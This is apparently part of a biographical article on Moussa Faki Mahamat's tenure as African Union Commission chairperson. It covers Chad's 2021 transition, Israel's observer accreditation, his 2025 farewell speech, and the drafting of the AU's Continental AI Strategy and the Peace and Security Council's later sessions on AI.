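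Handy (2021), in *AU balancing act on Chad's coup sets a disturbing precedent*, criticised the reasoning, arguing that there was little evidence that the rebels were foreigners and that the convention on mercenaries would not apply to Chadians. The PSC had also attached no penalties to its conditions. Handy reports that some members wanted immediate suspension, while Chad's neighbours opposed it for fear of instability. Augé and Djilo name Nigeria and Cameroon among the neighbours that lobbied for Chad. By contrast, the PSC had suspended Mali, where ECOWAS had taken a hard line.

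Faki was in an awkward position because Déby had made his career and sponsored his candidacy, and the Union now had to judge Déby's son. The German research institute SWP (2022) mentioned talk that Faki wanted Chad's presidency for himself in the same sentence as it described the AU's mild response. The Institute for Security Studies' *Inconsistencies cost the AU in Chad* says he "allegedly" supported the transition at first. Neither source shows that he swayed the PSC, where he had no vote, and the neighbours' lobbying is enough to explain the outcome. He carried out his instructions, naming the Senegalese professor Ibrahima Fall as high representative on 2 June, according to the African Union's *Nomination de professeur Ibrahima Fall Haut représentant de l'Union africaine* (2021).

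Faki broke publicly with Chad's government in 2022. Opening the country's national dialogue on 20 August, he said that after three decades Chad was back where it had started, still settling its politics by force, and that no community or party could govern it alone. The dialogue then extended the transition by 24 months and allowed the transition's leaders to stand for election, which broke two of the PSC's conditions. On 20 October the authorities violently suppressed protests. In November Faki asked the PSC to impose sanctions on Chad, but it reached no firm decision.

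Mahamat Déby later responded in a book, *De bédouin à président*. He called the speech a betrayal by a man who owed his offices to the late president, and claimed that Faki had talked of leading the transition himself while heads of state were gathered for the funeral. Faki's special adviser, Moussa Dago, replied in Tchad One that Mahamat Déby had applauded the speech, and that two of his aides came to Faki's home the next day to make threats. He added that Faki had accepted his share of responsibility for Chad's past, mostly in the Arabic part of the speech. Dago, a partisan witness, did not deny the claim about the funeral and said Faki would answer it when he chose.

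The last of the PSC's conditions was broken in May 2024, when Mahamat Déby stood for president and won. Radio France Internationale reported on Faki's silence. In *Clarification*, his spokesperson, Ebba Kalondo (2024), replied that the PSC had barred transitional leaders from standing and that Faki could not comment on the results without violating its decisions. She wrote that it was for the PSC to decide "on the fate of its decisions". This was legally correct, and it also spared Faki from congratulating or condemning a government he had already asked the PSC to punish.

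### Israel as an observer

Most of Faki's difficulties came from decisions that others made or failed to make, but the dispute over Israel began with his own decision in July 2021 to accredit the country as an observer to the AU. Observer status gives a non-member access to some meetings but no vote.

Several member states objected. Faki argued in a communiqué of 6 August that he had strictly followed the Union's rules on accreditation. Augé and Djilo treat this as a perfect example of his legalism. Even if the rules entitled him to decide, the decision remained unacceptable to governments that regarded relations with Israel as a political question for the states themselves.

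The objectors raised Israel's accreditation again at the Assembly of February 2022. The heads of state neither confirmed nor cancelled it, but took the decision away from Faki and gave it to a committee of seven. South Africa, Algeria and Nigeria opposed the accreditation, while Cameroon, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo supported it. Senegal, which then chaired the Union, held the remaining seat. The even split made a quick decision unlikely.

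Faki still criticised Israeli policy after the accreditation. In his farewell speech, he called the treatment of the Palestinians one of the worst injustices in human history and the war in Gaza a shame for all mankind.

### The farewell address

Faki gave that speech in Addis Ababa on 15 February 2025, the day the Assembly chose his successor. He paid tribute to Idriss Déby, whose death he called the worst pain of his two terms, and said he had visited all 55 member states at least once.

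He praised the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the Union's public health agency, for its work during the Covid-19 pandemic, but conceded that paying for health care remained a worry. The African Medicines Agency was only beginning to set up its headquarters in Kigali. He mentioned artificial intelligence once, in a passage on education. He also pointed to the African Continental Free Trade Area. Every state except Eritrea had signed the agreement and 48 had ratified it, by Oronje's count, though growth in trade between African countries was still limited.

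The Union became a permanent member of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, in 2023, and Faki presented the seat as the high point of the Union's new visibility. People Daily's *Pragmatism on war, unity marked Faki’s AUC tenure*, a sympathetic assessment from Kenya, also credits him with raising Africa's standing abroad. It is hard to say how much he contributed to winning the seat, since the decision to offer it belonged to the G20's members. The Union's member states still disagreed about who should represent Africa in its dealings with outside powers, a division that Faki called "unbearable".

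According to Oronje, the conflicts that Faki found in 2017 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan, Libya, Somalia and the Sahel were still going on when he left in 2025, and Sudan was also at war. Faki himself had set reducing the fighting as the test of his second term.

The sharpest part of the speech repeated a letter he had sent to the heads of state some months earlier. Faki Mahamat told them that the PSC's decisions sometimes contradicted the Union's principles and otherwise often remained "dead letters". He blamed member states for neglecting the decisions, and regional blocs for abusing subsidiarity, the idea that the organisation closest to a crisis should handle it first. On coups, he said the states could either abandon their rules or apply them seriously, revising them first if necessary. He said that reciting the rules while accepting constant violations was destroying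 the Union's credibility. He did not mention Chad, although it fitted this description better than any other case of his tenure. Panafrican News Agency's *Outgoing AUC chair Moussa Faki offers personal scorecard* (2025) named five countries still suspended over military rule: Burkina Faso, Gabon, Mali, Niger and Sudan. Oronje counts six, and the sixth is probably Guinea.

Faki also complained that the states had reduced the Chairperson's room for initiative, and asked them to match his powers to the duties they expected of him. Shortly before, he had warned the Executive Council that the Commission's powers were among the problems threatening the organisation's future, according to SenePlus' *Moussa Faki Mahamat alerte sur l’impact du déficit de financement*. His complaint is fair for Chad in November 2022, when he asked for sanctions and got no answer, but it does not explain why he called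 the Tigray campaign legitimate in December 2020, which nobody had obliged him to do.

Towards the end of the speech he apologised, saying he had perhaps underestimated the burden of the task, might have made mistakes and had missed chances to do better. He asked forgiveness if his shortcomings, which he did not specify, had harmed anyone. The Standard's *I apologise, says Moussa Faki as he exits tough AUC role* reported a standing ovation but quoted him as apologising for his "remarks". The English text of the speech has "shortcomings", and the French text, Faki Mahamat (2025), *Allocution du président de la Commission de l'Union africaine*, has the equivalent, "manquements".

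## His part in the African Union's artificial intelligence policy

In July 2024, about eight months before Faki's second term ended, the Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy on how its members should use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Faki's Commission prepared the strategy at ministers' request, and Amani Abou-Zeid, the Commissioner for infrastructure and energy, directed the work. Faki presented the text to the Executive Council but otherwise said very little about AI in public.

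### How the Commission made the strategy

The idea came from the member states' communication ministers, who met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in 2019 and called for a working group on AI, a common African position and a think tank to assess projects. It is unclear whom they asked to set up the working group. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) names the Commission, but the final *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) names the member states, which would mean the Commission was not responsible for even this first step.

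In November 2023 the same ministers' committee approved a conceptual framework setting out the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, endorsed it at its 44th session, on 14 and 15 February 2024, and told the Commission to speed up work on the strategy. It also asked for an African Digital Compact as Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology due that September. Both requests appear in the African Union's *Décision sur les rapports des Comités techniques spécialisés* (2024), in which the Council also stressed that its decisions should have no financial, legal or structural consequences for the Union.

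The Commission held online consultations in April and had a full draft by May. The task force that guided the drafting included experts from the Commission, the regional blocs, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and UNESCO. In the May draft, the Commission acknowledged UNESCO's "Technical and Financial support", but in the final version it thanked UNESCO only for technical support. At least part of the money for the drafting therefore seems to have come from outside the Union.

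UNESCO's influence is clearest in the one action area that the Commission added between May and July, bringing the total to fifteen. It covers information integrity and media literacy, which the draft had discussed but not listed as a separate area. Its proposed actions include training officials with a UNESCO online course and finishing an AU media literacy framework that UNESCO was helping to prepare.

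African communication ministers endorsed the strategy in June, according to We Are Tech Africa's *AU to evaluate AI strategy and digital compact in Accra* (2024). The Executive Council adopted it at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July. It probably did so on the first day, because CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024) quotes Abou-Zeid saying in an interview on Friday 19 July that the Council had approved it "yesterday". She also announced the decision to reporters, according to Arthur-Mensah's *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*, for the Ghana News Agency.

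Abou-Zeid signed the foreword, in which she urged African countries to put the strategy into practice. In the acknowledgements, the Commission credited the "leadership and guidance" to her, her department's director, Kamugisha Kazaura, and the head of its information society division, Waleed Hamdi. Souhila Amazouz, a digital policy officer, oversaw the coordination of the technical team. The Commission thanked more than 40 other contributors by name, but not Faki. He had not chosen Abou-Zeid either, as the member states had elected her.

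As head of the Commission, Faki was formally responsible for its work, and it delivered the strategy five months after the Council asked it to hurry. The drafting record contains no evidence that he shaped the content.

### What the strategy asks for

The strategy groups its fifteen action areas under five focus areas: using AI for development, building African capabilities, reducing risks, encouraging investment, and cooperating within Africa and abroad. It runs from 2025 to 2030, with a review in 2027, so almost all of the work fell to Faki's successor. The section on resources promises that the Union and its members will invest and look for partners, but it contains no budget.

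Member states have most of the responsibility and are supposed to write their own national strategies. The African Union counted only six with a separate AI strategy at the time: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Akana and King'ori expect the continental strategy to guide countries as they develop their own rules.

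The strategy gave the Commission three main tasks on safety: to carry out African-led research into the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI to the continent's people, economies, jobs and values; to hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security; and to set up an expert group on what AI means for peace and security. They appear in a "Call for Action" at the front of the strategy. The executive summary of the May draft did not include this call. A later section of the strategy adds a centre of excellence to study risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.

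In that section, "safety" mostly means protection against intrusion and misuse. A safe system keeps out unauthorised people, does not leak data, and has operators who find and contain any breach quickly. The strategy takes its list of main threats from a British government paper: online crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks, fake media that weaken trust in public institutions, and physical danger as AI enters infrastructure and military systems. The strategy also describes how AI could make a war more likely if a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one state strengthens its military posture in response, and its rivals then do the same.

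Under global governance, the strategy recommends that the Commission lead Africa's participation in debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but it does not explain what those risks are or what position the Commission should take. This is the closest the strategy comes to addressing people losing control of advanced AI systems, which the safety section does not discuss.

### What Faki said about AI

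Faki's fullest known statement on AI is two paragraphs of his report to the Executive Council in Accra, given just before the council adopted the strategy (Faki Mahamat, 2024, *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*). He spoke of AI's "ambivalence", said some of its uses could contradict commonly accepted ethical principles, and told the ministers that they knew how sensitive this was for African "cultures, beliefs and values". He said the Union had prepared the strategy and the digital compact "in a spirit of critical vigilance".

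He said that both texts, once adopted, would help to argue for the African position in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, ahead of the United Nations Summit of the Future in September. He also said the summit's major theme was "Governing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of humanity". The summit covered far more than AI, so he had probably confused its theme with the title of *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report of a United Nations advisory body.

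In the same speech, Faki Mahamat complained that the Union habitually created bodies without the means to make them work. He also warned that capping members' contributions at 200 million dollars, instead of the 250 million the Council had set in 2023, left the Union's policies out of line with its finances. He did not apply either criticism to the AI strategy, but both fit it well, because the strategy proposes an expert group, a centre of excellence and a regional fund with no budget for any of them.

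On 21 July, Faki addressed heads of state in the same city and did not mention AI or the new strategy. In that speech, he urged Africa to speak with one voice at major international meetings (Faki Mahamat, 2024, *Discours de S.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*). His examples of the strategic subjects on the G20's agenda were financial reform, climate change, debt and the energy transition.

He did not mention AI at the Summit of the Future on 22 September either. In his speech, *Intervention de S.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat* (Faki Mahamat, 2024), he counted the conditions for a successful digital revolution among the best keys to the future. He welcomed the Global Digital Compact because its aims overlapped with those of Agenda 2063. He said the Union had strategies for all these subjects but admitted that a lack of money and poor governance badly hampered them. The speech was short and had to cover the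 whole summit, but he had recommended the AI strategy to ministers for this summit two months earlier.

Faki Mahamat mentioned AI once in his farewell address, describing it as the newest field of a worldwide competition for which African education had to prepare. He then listed mining policy, agriculture, infrastructure, climate change and humanitarian aid among the Commission's areas of work, but did not mention the AI strategy.

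Faki treated AI as a source of risk in only one of these four speeches, the one to the Executive Council. His concern was ethical and cultural, and he did not give an example of a harmful use or propose a rule. He did not discuss autonomous weapons or the control of advanced systems. The head of an international organisation might give the same general caution about any powerful technology, and it falls well short of a developed view on AI risk.

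### The Peace and Security Council and the advisory group

The PSC had held its first session on AI on 13 June 2024, a month before the Accra meeting. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* (2024) lists Abou-Zeid and Adeoye, the Commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, as speakers, but not Faki. His absence means little, because the session was for ambassadors and his two Commissioners were responsible for the subject.

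The members asked the Commission for a study of how AI affects peace, security and democracy, and for a common African position on the subject. They also wanted rules for the responsible use of AI in military operations, and early-warning systems that use AI to detect signs of conflict. They instructed an AU legal expert to prepare a position on how the laws of war apply to AI. They asked Adeoye's department, working with Abou-Zeid's, to set up an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance, and to report back every six months.

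The request for a study partly repeated an earlier one. In 2022 the PSC had already asked for a comprehensive study of emerging technologies and new media, as Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the PSC, pointed out on the eve of the session in *Looking into the future* (2024). It also noted that the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, had just published a separate white paper on regulating AI. Two parts of the Union were therefore writing AI policy at the same time.

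Adeoye's department issued the advisory group's terms of reference in February 2025, eight months after the PSC's request and two months after the first six-monthly report would have been due. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) dates the group's first meeting to 6 March and treats it as the expert group proposed in the strategy. If they are the same group, the Commission completed one of its three safety tasks under Faki, a week before he handed over to Youssouf.

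### Youssouf and the policy after Faki

Youssouf gave a full speech on AI in his first week, at the PSC's second session on the subject, held for ministers on 20 March 2025. In *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf*, Youssouf (2025) said that AI could detect rising tension from satellite images and social media, help mediators map each side's grievances, and trace terrorist groups' money. He warned that these groups were already using AI and could spread propaganda or impersonate politicians with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. He also named cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, breaches of privacy and biased decisions as risks.

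He proposed five steps to the member states: strong regulation, better use of AI against terrorism, closer cooperation, more training and investment in skills, and monitoring of AI's effects on society. He wanted the advisory group to help with all of them, especially regulation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Faki, who never had a ministerial session on AI to address. Youssouf also spoke after Faki's Commission had put the strategy and the advisory group in place. Parts of Youssouf's speech were too confident. For example, he said that AI "currently plays a pivotal role in preventing conflicts" but did not name a conflict it had prevented. Still, he set out particular threats and proposed responses, which Faki had not done.

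Youssouf spoke about AI again in April 2025 at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where he called for money and regulation, according to Xinhua's *AU Commission Chief Urges Africa to Mobilize Resources for AI Development*. The following month, the Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa, where AI was declared a strategic priority, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). In February 2026, the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the Union's champion for AI and digital health.

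The PSC met on AI for a third time on 16 April 2026, again at ministerial level. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026), the members called for African "AI sovereignty", meaning that Africa should shape and control the technology it uses. They supported rules based on "meaningful human control". They asked the Commission to speed up the creation of an African fund for AI and to explore setting up a centre of excellence, which the strategy had proposed almost two years earlier. They also asked it to hurry with the study and the common position they had requested in June 2024, which were still unfinished.

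In *From Optimism to AI Realism* (June 2026), Dersso and Habu of Amani Africa judged that this session had begun a shift from enthusiasm to realism. They described the PSC's first session as "techno-optimism" and praised the third for paying attention to Africa's weak position in the AI industry. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, since in 2024 the members had already asked for military safeguards and action against AI-generated falsehoods.

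Dersso and Habu still found serious gaps. They wanted the PSC to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, the electricity and water that data centres consume, job losses on a continent with a young population, and governments' use of facial recognition and other surveillance. They also warned that the Union's many separate AI initiatives could leave it without a coherent policy. Amani Africa had raised this risk before the first session in 2024, when Faki was still in office.
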